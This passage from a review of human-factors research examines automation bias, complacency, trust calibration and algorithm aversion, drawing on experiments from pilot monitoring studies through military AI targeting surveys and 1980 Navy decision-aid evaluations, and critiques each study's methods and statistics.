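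In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether accountability affected how professional pilots monitored automation. Pilots used to computerised cockpits flew simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. But in a separate experiment by the same researchers, students who expected to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds.

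Professionals may already feel as responsible as an experimenter can make them, which would explain the difference between pilots and students but not a more recent result on AI hiring advice. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, reminding users that the final decision was theirs did not help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did. Requiring reviewers to sign for each decision is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself.

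### Whether people were right to look elsewhere

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed failures do not prove complacency. A supervisor with several tasks can check each display only from time to time. Even someone who checks a reliable system at the best possible rate will miss some of its failures. On this view, an experimenter who wants to demonstrate complacency has to show that people checked less often than they should have.

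In the gauge experiment, a fault that the computer missed stayed visible for ten seconds. If a single glance is enough to recognise a fault, a person who looks every ten seconds will catch them all, and one who looks every 31 seconds will catch about 32 per cent. With the more reliable computer, a person would have to look 60 times in ten minutes to be sure of catching the two faults it missed. Someone who also had to manage a joystick and a set of fuel pumps might reasonably decide not to look that often.

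Two of Parasuraman's results count against this defence. People with the varying computer caught far more of its failures without doing any worse on the joystick or the fuel, so those with the constant computers apparently had attention to spare. And seven missed faults per block are a much better reason to look at the gauges than two, yet people who faced seven did not catch a significantly larger share. (The small groups make this second result less secure.)

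In reply to the first result, Moray's side argues that when a computer's reliability changes, its supervisor has to keep checking how reliable it is now, so a sensible person would sample it more often than a computer whose reliability is constant. The experimenters also never told participants how much a missed fault mattered compared with a badly kept fuel level. Without that information, nobody can calculate the best sampling rate or prove that people fell below it.

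To settle the question, researchers need to record what people look at and compare it with the best rate of checking, given how often the system fails and how serious its failures are. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a task that provides such a record. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule while an aid diagnosed its faults. Readings were hidden until a student clicked on a tank, flow meter or graph, which then showed its reading for ten seconds. Confirming most diagnoses took two to four particular readings, so the computer recorded exactly how much of the necessary evidence each student had looked at.

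In two earlier studies with this kind of task, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who did had usually accepted diagnoses without a full check. Only a minority of the participants who had checked everything made the same mistake. Participants who had never seen the aid fail in training checked less than those who had.

Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of good advice did. They also identified three ways of following a wrong diagnosis. Some people did not open all the readings they needed. Others saw the contradictory reading but decided to believe the aid anyway. A third group opened the right readings but did not take in what they showed. Sampling theory could justify only the first group's behaviour. The third group's error also shows that click records and eye trackers can prove that evidence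 was in front of a person, but not that the person took it in.

These studies judged participants against the standard of a complete check. That standard fits instructions to verify every diagnosis, but Moray's argument also requires weighing the time a check takes against the harm a missed error does. In the example of the company accounts, a reviewer skips checks because errors are too rare to justify the time. That reviewer would look complacent in a record of clicks but would be making the right choice, at least until the error rate, the time or the harm changed.

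### Reviewers of AI output

The effort of rejecting advice also affects people who check AI systems. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they controlled the errors. Each person checked ten figures. The first three were all correct for some people and all wrong for others. Some people only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to correct them. Some could earn a bonus for accuracy.

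People who had to correct a wrong figure themselves were more likely to accept it. For them, approving it was the quickest way to finish, just as ignoring the gauges left more time for the joystick. An organisation can avoid this by letting reviewers flag an error and having someone else correct it. The bonus had no consistent effect, which fits the mixed results of attempts to make people feel accountable.

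The strongest predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, measured in a survey a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall than people who favoured automation. This does not establish that an employer should hire sceptics. Someone who objects more readily will score well when many of the figures are wrong, as the first three were for half the participants. But they could do harm with an AI that is rarely wrong, as in the example of 1,000 recommendations. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes but did not change them, so it is unclear whether making people more sceptical would improve their work.

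Medical diagnosis shows the same mixture of gains and new errors as Skitka's first experiment. BrainFacts describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians checked knee scans for torn ligaments. With an AI's help, their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Those mistakes affected fewer than 2 in every 100 readings, while the AI helped to prevent mistakes in about 9 in 100. The researchers then adjusted the AI to give it fewer opportunities to mislead people. Changing the aid may be more dependable than asking clinicians to be careful, since prompts and orders to verify achieved little in the 1990s.

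Beck and colleagues reproduced one condition of the 1990s experiments well, in that disagreeing with the machine took extra effort. But their participants had no competing task, and ten figures are too few to show the change that Parasuraman saw after about 20 minutes. Beck and colleagues also varied people's first experience of the machine by starting with three right or three wrong answers, which is different from keeping its reliability steady or varying it for two hours. Their result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the constant-reliability effect in AI review.

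Testing that effect on a coding agent or a diagnostic system would take much longer sessions. If an AI is right 99 per cent of the time, only about one in ten reviewers who each check ten cases will see an error. Experimenters can plant extra errors, as they did in the test of experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos, but planting many makes a reliable system unreliable. A closer replication of the 1993 experiment would give reviewers other work to do, plant few errors, and compare a steady error rate with one that varies around the same average. It would also record which files, scans or test results each reviewer opened, to distinguish reviewers who never looked from those who looked and still approved the error.

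## Experiments on when people accept, reject or switch off advice

The gauge experiments concerned people who checked an automated system too seldom. Supervisors can also reject a good system's advice or turn the system off, which is called disuse. In the 1980s researchers began to study that choice by asking how much people trusted a machine and how much they trusted themselves. The US Army later published experiments on people who rejected an aid that performed better than they did. More recently, cadets and serving soldiers have judged advice attributed to AI.

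### Trust and self-confidence in a pasteurising plant

Bonnie Muir based her account of trust in machines on research into trust between people. She divided trust into predictability (whether the machine behaves the same way each time), dependability (whether people can count on it to do its job) and faith (the belief that it will cope with situations nobody has yet seen). She expected trust to rest on predictability at first and on faith last, to drop quickly after a failure, and to return slowly while the machine ran without errors.

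She and Neville Moray tested the order on a simulated milk pasteurising plant. *Revisiting Trust in Machines* points out that their results, published in 1996, showed the reverse order, with faith first. That order has not held up either, since *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) followed the same procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability predicted overall trust best.

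Muir's prediction about failures has better support. John Lee ran four experiments with a similar plant under Moray's supervision at the University of Illinois, and reported them in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, describes the procedure. Participants ran a simulated orange-juice plant for two hours a day over three days. They could operate each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and could switch at any time. One subsystem failed periodically under either kind of control. Participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual skill.

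Even a brief fault lowered trust for several trials. For example, if a fault cut someone's trust from 8 to 5 on a ten-point scale, and each trouble-free trial restored 40 per cent of the remaining loss, trust would be 6.2 after one good trial, 6.9 after two and 7.4 after three. The operator would trust the controller less during those trials than before the fault, even though it was working just as well.

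Trust alone did not predict whether people used the automation. They tended to use it when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and to work by hand when it did not. Lee and Moray fitted a statistical model which, in simplified form, is

use of automation now = a × previous use + b × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias + chance

Here a and b are weights estimated from the data, and personal bias is a person's standing preference for manual or automatic control. The model accounted for between 61 and 87 per cent of the variation in the use of the three controllers. Part of that fit comes from habit and personal bias, so it does not show that trust alone determines what people do. Dzindolet and colleagues stressed that participants rarely changed how they ran a subsystem during a session, even after it failed. A supervisor's trust can therefore fall a long way before their behaviour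 changes.

Self-confidence matters because an aid's value depends on how well the operator would do without it. An operator who rates his trust in an automatic controller at 7 out of 10 may sensibly use it if he rates his own skill at 5 and switch it off if he rates his skill at 9. Both ratings can be wrong. The calibration experiments found that most people overrate their accuracy on hard questions, and someone who does so will reject an aid when it would help most.

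In Lee's fourth experiment, operators looked more often at automation they did not trust. Distrust therefore gives some protection against complacency and missed failures, but a long run of good performance may remove that protection.

Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, doubted that results from the plant would carry over to consumer products, which seldom need continuous monitoring or cause serious harm when they fail. Military equipment is more like the plant in both respects. In 1998 the Air Force published Raeth and Reising's *Building the LeM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, which modelled how a pilot's trust affects the division of work with an active decision aid. According to Lee's later review, *Trust in automation*, people's trust in automation may not match its reliability because they form trust by analogy and feeling as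 well as by analysis.

### Rejecting an aid that does better

Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues gave students a military task with a clear right answer. Each student saw about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, for three-quarters of a second apiece. About half showed a soldier in some degree of camouflage. The aid was a supposed computer routine that looked for contrasts suggesting a person and reported "present" or "absent".

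In one set of experiments, students made a decision, rated their confidence in it, and then saw the aid's answer. At the end they chose whether their own decisions or the aid's would count towards a reward, a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Some students first learned how many errors they and the aid had made. Even when the aid had done far better, 81 per cent chose their own decisions. In a related study by Moes and others, the aid had made half as many errors as the student over 200 trials, and 67 per cent still ignored the aid.

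Students lost little by choosing wrongly. If a student erred on 30 per cent of photographs and the aid on 15 per cent, choosing to be paid for their own answers would cost the student an average of 75 cents in coupons. Some students may have preferred to be paid for their own work. When they explained their choice in writing, nearly a quarter said they trusted the aid less than themselves, so stated distrust does not account for most of the disuse.

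In another experiment, Dzindolet and colleagues showed students the aid's answer before they gave their own, and the students relied on it too much. On an error measure from signal detection theory, where zero is perfect, they scored 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, regardless of whether they had been told the aid was 60, 75 or 90 per cent accurate. The researchers concluded that seeing advice first encourages overreliance, while committing to an answer first encourages disuse.

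This comparison is only indirect evidence about timing. One experiment measured errors on individual photographs and the other measured a single choice about payment, so the difference in results could come from the question as much as from the order. Treated as plain error rates, and with an aid that is right on 180 of 200 photographs, the figures imply about 5 errors on the 20 photographs where the aid was wrong and 23 on the 180 where it was right. Following bad advice would then account for a minority of the mistakes, even though errors were more frequent when the aid was wrong.

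In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) then studied how people respond when they see an aid fail. Students with little experience of the aid first assumed it was reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was more accurate than they were. One obvious error may greatly reduce trust because the student can see that a person would have got it right, while the aid's successes on difficult photographs go unnoticed.

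This changed when students were given an explanation of why the aid might err. They then trusted it more and relied on it more, even when this was not warranted. A detector that searches for human-shaped contrasts can mistake a shadow for a soldier, and knowing that makes the error seem less stupid. But someone who knows this still doesn't know how often the detector makes that mistake, or whether it does better than the person looking at the screen.

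### Training people when to trust an aid

Marvin Cohen, Raja Parasuraman and Jared Freeman proposed in 1998 that designers stop trying to raise or lower trust in general. In their model, Argument-based Probabilistic Trust, trust is the probability a user assigns to the aid being right in a particular situation. Training should therefore teach users when the aid performs well and when it performs badly.

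Suppose an aid for identifying vehicles is right 98 per cent of the time in open country and 58 per cent of the time in towns, and that four in five cases come from open country. An analyst working alone is right 80 per cent of the time in both places. Always accepting the aid's answer gives 90 per cent accuracy overall, while accepting it in open country and overriding it in towns gives 94.4 per cent.

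Such training amounts to task information about the aid. Unlike the explanation that Dzindolet's students received, it ties each reason for failure to a condition the user can recognise and to an error rate. But somebody has to measure those rates, and remeasure them whenever the aid changes.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question in a much larger group of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could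 change their answer. The recommendation came with a statement that its source either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.

People changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. With advice from the algorithm, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, rose to 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a version of a familiar pattern in which beginners overrate what they know. In their view, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot use it appropriately.

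The curve supports only part of that reading. The most knowledgeable participants changed their answers less often than the least knowledgeable, so by this measure alone they were more averse to advice. But changing an answer can be right or wrong, so to show that their reliance was appropriate, the experiment would need evidence that they followed good advice and rejected bad advice more reliably than others did.

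For each extra aircraft that participants had identified correctly in practice, the rate at which they changed their answers after AI advice fell by about one percentage point, as one would expect from Lee and Moray's account of self-confidence. In a related 2024 study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked people to decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. Some participants used software that labels people and objects on a screen. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes, where participants felt sure of what they could see.

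### Cadets at West Point

Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers, took part in the same experiment in May 2025. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They looked for two errors in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide: automation bias, which meant following wrong advice from the algorithm, and algorithm aversion, which meant failing to follow right advice.

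| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds scored as automation bias | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds scored as algorithm aversion | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the algorithm when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a model that adjusts for differences in practice scores, attitudes to AI, background in AI, age and sex. Its figures are about twice those in the second row because the second row's percentages seem to be shares of all the easy rounds with an algorithm, and the algorithm's advice was wrong in only half of those rounds. The cadets' result is more striking because they were better at the task. Wrong advice can mislead only a person whose first answer was right, so cadets probably had more opportunities to be misled, yet they were misled less often.

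The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals do not fit that description. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used an algorithm, so cadets would have seen algorithm advice in about 524 easy rounds. The percentages for cadets are based on 516 rounds, which is close to that total, so they appear to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet.

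If so, the advice was right in about 258 of those rounds, and 229 of these, nearly nine in ten, were scored as aversion. Many of those cadets must have already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The near-equal rates do not show that cadets and the public were equally averse to algorithms, or that aversion was the more common error. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a person may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the advice.

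The experiment tested for algorithm aversion in its usual sense, rejecting advice because it comes from a machine, by varying the source of the advice. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of rounds when an algorithm advised them and 6.1 per cent when a human analyst did. Comparable members of the public changed theirs in 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. The difference between sources was not statistically significant in either group, so there was little sign of aversion.

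Cadets responded more to the description of testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the source was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. The experimenters had made the advice right half the time under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to what they had been told and not to a difference in accuracy. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust, and it was a sensible response to the information the cadets had. An officer who gives weight to test results will do well when the tests are honest and resemble the conditions of use.

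The study also cannot show that West Point's teaching caused the gap, because it did not assign anyone to receive training. The cadets volunteered in return for a little course credit, and 45 per cent of those invited completed the survey, which took a median of 12 minutes. The public answered in 2022, when far fewer people had used AI chatbots than in 2025, when the cadets answered. Cadets scored higher on every measure of background in AI, but in the model that background did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The difference could also have come from selection for the academy, general military training or cadets taking the task more seriously.

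Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), overstates the experiment's findings. Michael Horowitz was more careful in the article, saying that the results suggest such training could work and that cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting aid

For *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants used intelligence attributed either to the aid or to human analysts to decide whether to approve strikes.

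Participants in the study approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from people. The gap was widest for strikes that would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and civilian property). Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that more detailed information removed the difference and that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

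This is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, since the source of the intelligence changed the decision. The stakes may explain why the source made almost no difference at West Point. Identifying an aircraft in a survey harms no one, whereas people in the Israeli scenarios had to decide whether to accept civilian deaths based on intelligence from a machine. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016), in *In Automation We Trust?*, had found something similar when 126 people chose routes for a military convoy after receiving conflicting suggestions from a person and a computer. Their trust in the human adviser rose with the risk they perceived.

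Preferring the human source is a mistake only if the aid is at least as reliable as the analysts. A soldier who knows how intelligence officers work, and can question them, may have good reason to want more evidence from an unfamiliar system before approving a strike that could kill civilians. To measure how much the preference harms decisions, experimenters would need scenarios in which they knew which targets were sound.

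### Single decisions and long shifts

None of these results rules out complacency. Survey participants saw each scenario on its own and had to answer it, so they could not fail to notice it. In the aircraft experiments, people also had to identify the target themselves before seeing the advice. Supervisors at work may not have to do this, and their most common error may be to let a recommendation through without examining it. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not detect errors of omission.

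The survey was also too short for complacency to develop. In the 1993 gauge experiment, complacency appeared only after the first ten minutes, and the median cadet took only slightly longer than that to finish the whole survey. Cadets also had no reason to relax, since the algorithm was wrong half the time and they had no history of good results with it.

The volume of recommendations also matters. Shereshevsky illustrates how AI changes targeting by contrasting a human process that finds a hundred targets in a year with a system that produces fifty in a day. An officer who is wary of the first recommendation may scarcely read the fortieth. Lee found that operators look less often at automation they trust, which suggests that if a targeting aid seems to perform well for weeks, officers may lose some of their initial aversion and check its recommendations less.

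Experiments on acceptance and experiments on monitoring therefore measure different aspects of a person's behavior. The soldiers who demanded more from an AI in a scenario with heavy civilian harm might still miss an error in a routine case at the end of a shift.

### Whether explanations made acceptance better

*Black Box Warfare* presents the effect of explanations as an improvement, with less aversion to the aid and more thoughtful evaluation of its recommendations. According to a reader's summary of the paper on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the second experiment added three items of source data to the strike scenarios, and the preference for human analysts shrank. The summary also lists factors that went with higher approval of strikes, including vengefulness towards the adversary and conservative politics, neither of which has any bearing on whether the intelligence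 is right.

Source data can improve a decision if it helps the officer tell strongly supported targets from weakly supported ones. The officer should then approve more of the strongly supported targets and fewer of the others. A smaller gap between AI and human advice does not show this, because the gap would also shrink if the extra detail made every recommendation more persuasive. Dzindolet's students reacted that way when an explanation raised their trust in aids that did not deserve it. In *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, Oduor also found that merely presenting an aid's algorithm, as text or as a diagram, affected how much people said they trusted the aid.

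Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are sound, and an explanation raises acceptance of both sound and unsound ones from 60 to 80 per cent.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations accepted, of 90 | 54 | 72 |
| Unsound recommendations accepted, of 10 | 6 | 8 |

The officers are no better at telling sound advice from unsound, but they accept 18 more good recommendations and 2 more bad ones. That is a gain if accepting a bad recommendation does less than nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one, which is probably true for a parts-ordering system. When the decision is whether to strike a house full of civilians, an officer who refuses can often ask for more intelligence and decide again, so the extra acceptance could easily do more harm than the aversion to advice it replaced.

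## Trials of aids that recommended an action

An experimenter knows whether a photograph contains a camouflaged soldier, and so can tell whether someone was right to follow an aid's advice about it. Nobody can look up the best hour to launch an air strike, so researchers testing an aid for that decision must first choose a criterion, the standard of correctness against which they score people's choices. In 1976 Peterson and colleagues could not identify a benchmark for measuring performance with their missile-defence aid, which was one reason they relied on a questionnaire. Four years later, evaluators working for the same Navy project did score people's decisions, and the benefit they found depended heavily on the criterion.

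### The strike timing aid

Siegel and Madden (1980), in *Evaluations of Operational Decision Aids. 1. The Strike Timing Aid*, tested an aid that the firm Analytics had built for officers who plan flights from an aircraft carrier. It helps an officer who has already decided to attack choose when to do so. The aid uses hourly forecasts of how many of the carrier's aircraft will be ready, what fighters and ground defences the enemy will have, and how likely good visibility is at the target and the carrier. In one problem, the attacking crews could expect to meet about 33 enemy fighters at 6 a.m. but only 22 at 11 a.m.

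A mathematical model of the battle then estimates both sides' losses for each launch time. The aid combines these losses into one number:

Expected value of launching at time t = Σ vᵢ × nᵢ(t)

Here nᵢ(t) is the model's estimate of how many units of type i would be lost or destroyed in the strike, and vᵢ is the value of each one, negative for the carrier's own aircraft. In the trial, losing one of the carrier's fighters counted as −6 and destroying a ground target that could not shoot back counted as 5. A launch predicted to destroy eight such targets and lose three fighters would score 40 − 18, or 22. The launch time with the highest score was in effect the aid's recommendation.

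The aid also gave a range around each estimate. In one problem, the best hour scored 43.9 with a range from 9 to 70, and the worst scored 25.2 with a range from −26 to 61. The researchers set the values for the trial, though an officer using the aid at sea would set them himself.

Sixty people took part. Half had naval flying experience, averaging more than nine years in aviation and 88 carrier landings. The other half were midshipmen in the officer training programme at the University of Pennsylvania. In each of eight problems, participants ranked six possible launch times. Everyone received the forecasts of forces and weather, and each of the five versions of the aid went to twelve people.

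| Version | What it added to the forecasts | Distance from the aid's ranking | Distance from the officers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aid | Projected losses, expected value and ranges | 2.20 | 5.40 |
| Value only | Expected value and ranges | 2.95 | 5.40 |
| Losses only | Projected losses and ranges | 2.96 | 6.31 |
| No ranges | Projected losses and expected value | 2.74 | 6.72 |
| No aid | Nothing | 6.60 | 6.58 |

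The last two columns show how far people's rankings were from each of two criteria. A score of 0 means that someone's ranking matched the criterion exactly on the two best and two worst times, and 16 means a complete reversal. Random rankings would average about 8.7.

### Two criteria, two results

The two criteria were the aid's own ranking and that of a panel of four naval officers. The officers ranked the launch times separately, explained their reasons to one another and could then revise their rankings. If they still disagreed, the researchers used the middle ranking.

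Without the aid, people's rankings were as far from the aid's ranking as from the officers', and only moderately better than chance. The full aid cut the distance from its own ranking by two-thirds, but the distance from the officers' ranking by less than a fifth. When the five versions were measured against the officers' ranking, differences as large as those found would arise by chance about one time in ten.

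The trial showed clearly that the aid moved people towards its own answer. Those who saw only the projected losses came about as close to that answer as those who saw only the expected value, so people were not merely copying the expected value, but the losses came from the same model. On the aid's scale, an unaided person's first choice was worth 5.6 points less than the best available time, or nearly the value of one fighter. With the full aid the shortfall was 0.5 points. This is a real improvement if the model is right, but people's agreement with the model cannot show whether it is. Siegel and Madden recognised this and described the comparison as "assessing the aid against its own output".

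On two of the eight problems, the panel chose to attack early because many enemy aircraft were parked on the ground and intelligence suggested that they were about to attack. The officers thought that striking first was worth losing more of their own aircraft. Analytics had written the problems to suit the aid, but the aid's model could not count the benefit of preventing an attack. In one of these problems it gave the panel's favourite time a slightly negative value, and in the other it ranked the times in almost the opposite order to the panel.

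An officer who knows about such an omission can still use the aid. Suppose it gives a launch at six o'clock 10 points and a launch at ten o'clock 30. If the officer expects enemy bombers to take off at seven, he can ask whether destroying them on the ground is worth more than the 20 points the aid estimates he would lose by launching early. If it is, he should launch early. Miller, Morris and colleagues (1980) recommended this attitude in another report for the Navy, *Analytic Procedures for Designing and Evaluating Decision Aids*. They argued that a commander wastes his own insight if he simply accepts an aid's answer, and wastes valid information if he simply rejects it. They wanted him to treat the aid as a special kind of expert, whose opinion he weighs along with everything else he knows.

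The panel's ranking is also fallible. It came from four people, and nobody tested whether they would give the same rankings a second time. The panel also had more information than the aid's model could use, and perhaps more than the participants had. The sample problem sheet lists forces and weather but no warning of an enemy attack, so the participants may not have had the panel's reason for launching early.

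### The factor of five

Siegel and Madden report in their summary that the aid increased the validity of decisions "by a factor of five". To get this figure, they looked up the aid's expected value for the launch time the panel preferred in each problem and for the time each participant chose, then correlated the two sets of values. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for.

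| Problems included | Correlation with full aid | Correlation without aid | Ratio of the squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.39 | 0.27 | 2.1 |
| The six without an early attack | 0.87 | 0.33 | 7.0 |
| Average of the two rows | 0.71 | 0.30 | 5.6 |

The factor of five comes from the last row, where the aid accounts for 50 per cent of the variation compared with 9 per cent. In that row, the six problems that suited the aid count twice and the two that did not suit it count once. The factor could be two or seven, depending on which problems one includes.

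None of these ratios means that people with the aid made five times as many good decisions or lost a fifth as many aircraft. Squaring the correlations also exaggerates the contrast, because the average correlation rose only from 0.30 to 0.71, a factor of 2.4. Even this test against the officers was not fully independent of the aid, which supplied the values on both sides of the comparison.

On the six ordinary problems, the values of the times people chose correlated with the values of the officers' choices at 0.87 with the aid and 0.33 without it. When the other two problems are included, the correlations fall to 0.39 and 0.27. The aid seems to have helped where its model covered what mattered, and to have led people away from the officers' choices where it did not. This is only a reasonable suspicion, because there were just two problems where the model fell short.

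### One or two displays

The full aid offered nine displays, five of forecasts and four of results. To find out which ones mattered, Siegel and Madden calculated how well the information in each display predicted people's rankings. Researchers using the lens model estimate the weight a judge gives each cue in much the same way.

With the full aid, the displayed information accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in the rankings, compared with 13 per cent in the group without the aid. About four-fifths of the 54 per cent came from two forecasts, the weather at the target and the enemy's air defences, which the group without the aid also had. Siegel and Madden explain the difference by arguing that seeing the projected losses taught people which forecasts mattered. In the terms of the feedback experiments, the aid supplied task information.

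They also concluded that people relied on one or two considerations and ignored most of the rest, including the expected value. The regression alone can't prove this. The aid calculated the expected value partly from the weather, so a person who followed the recommendation exactly could appear to be following the weather. The computer logged every display that people opened, which would have allowed a more direct test, but the analysis of selective use relied on the regression and on what people said afterwards.

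The interviews do support part of the conclusion. Experienced flyers said that when the forecasts all pointed to the same launch time, they based their decision on them. When the forecasts conflicted, they weighed their own losses against the targets destroyed. Some compared their choice with the expected value and reconsidered if the two differed a lot, which is close to what Miller and colleagues recommended. The regression also showed that projected losses and expected value mattered most on problems where launch times differed little in value.

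Removing any one kind of result made no statistically reliable difference to how close people came to the aid's ranking. Siegel and Madden concluded that people can use only a limited amount of information at once and that the aid probably offered too much. Participants asked for fewer, combined displays, and most preferred tables to graphs.

Removing the ranges had an ambiguous effect. People without them were slightly further from the aid's ranking, and were no closer to the officers' ranking than people with no aid. This may mean that the ranges made people more careful about the aid's estimates, but with twelve people in each group it could also be chance. The version without ranges showed zeros in their place, so where other people saw an expected loss of "5 (2, 7)", this group saw "5 (0, 0)". A training video vaguely attributed the zeros to a lack of variability. The group was therefore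 shown false certainty, which is different from having no information about uncertainty.

Nobody in the group without ranges said they needed a measure of uncertainty, so a designer who asked only that group would have concluded that nobody wanted ranges. Among experienced flyers who had the ranges, about half found the averages more useful and half valued both averages and ranges.

The flyers liked the aid overall. Most said they would use it in combat as one more source of information if the weather and intelligence reports fed into it were accurate, but in their experience those reports often were not. Asked why they favored the aid, they usually said it stood "head and shoulders above the competition", since there was nothing to compare it with. Flying experience made little difference to performance. The flyers' first choices scored slightly better than the midshipmen's on the aid's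 own measure, but the difference was not reliable.

### The emission control aid

The same evaluators tested an aid for deciding which radars a group of warships should switch on. Radar gives warning of an attack, but its signals also help an enemy find the ships and tell them apart. Madden and Siegel (1980), in *Evaluations of Operational Decision Aids. 2. The Emissions Control Aid*, describe a program that scored a plan the officer entered but did not propose one itself.

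The aid simulated one attack by low, slow missiles and another by high, fast ones. It assumed the enemy would use the ships' radar signals to guess how valuable each ship was and aim accordingly. It then calculated what share of the group's total value would survive. In one example, 59 per cent of the value survived the fast missiles with every radar switched on. The aircraft carrier accounted for 940 of the group's 1,506 points, so a good score depended largely on protecting it.

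Sixteen officers who taught at the US Naval Academy each planned for eight situations, four with the aid and four without. Without it, they had maps of radar coverage, a calculator and their own judgment. The share of the group's value that survived was about 25 per cent higher for plans made with the aid. As with the strike timing aid's ranking, the aid itself calculated this score. This time, officers using the aid could also see the score before handing in their plans and keep changing the settings until it rose.

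The 25 per cent therefore measures how much better people do when they can see the score they are trying to raise. That is still useful to know, because nobody can run such a simulation by hand. But unless the model's enemy behaves like a real one, the result does not support the claim that more ships would survive, and the officers doubted that the model was realistic in this respect. Half of them thought an enemy would have other sources of information. Many pointed out that someone watching the ships or listening to their communications could identify the most valuable ones anyway. In that case, switching off the carrier's radars would still raise the aid's score, even though it would give up warning time and conceal nothing.

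Despite these doubts, every officer said the aid increased his confidence in his plans, and all of them trusted its calculations more than their own. A person can trust a program's arithmetic while doubting its assumptions, but the danger is that confidence in the arithmetic carries over to the plan. Fifteen of the sixteen said they would be comfortable using the aid in combat, although some wanted major changes first.

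Madden and Siegel also compared each plan with the best one the model could produce. By this standard, people set 82 per cent of the radars correctly with the aid and 72 per cent without it. Most mistakes were radars left off that should have been on. The aid reduced these mistakes, but even people who could see the score left more radars off than the model recommended.

Half of the officers had received more than a day of extra training, including six rules for hiding ships, but the training made no measurable difference. Officers without it worked out much the same rules from the aid, then used them on the problems they had to solve without the aid. The 25 per cent may therefore understate the gap between users and people who have never seen the aid. The carry-over also means that officers were learning the aid's assumptions about the enemy, including any that were wrong.

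### From the laboratory to the fleet

The Navy project planned three stages of testing. The developers would test each aid first, then an independent evaluator would, and then naval users would if the Navy was considering the aid for the fleet. The two evaluations in 1980 were second-stage tests of unfinished prototypes, and neither records a trial at sea. Madden and Siegel wanted changes to the emission control aid's calculations before anyone took it further.

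The Navy already used computer aids elsewhere. Spector, Hayes and Crain (1976), in *The Impact of Computer-Based Decision Aids on Organization Structure*, studied four organisations that had introduced them, including ships' combat centres and an office that planned officers' assignments. The combat centres used the Naval Tactical Data System, which mainly collected, shared and displayed information about aircraft and ships. Some existing aids used simple rules to recommend or assign weapons against air attacks, but Miller and colleagues found that these gave the user little say in the evaluation. They expected better weapon-assignment aids to have the same problem unless designers first found a way for officers to enter their own judgments and uncertainties.

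### Expert systems outside their rules

The model behind the strike timing aid did not account for pre-emptive attacks. The rule-based expert systems of the 1980s had similar gaps. Engineers call such a system brittle when it does well on the cases its rules cover but fails on others, often without any sign that a case falls outside those rules.

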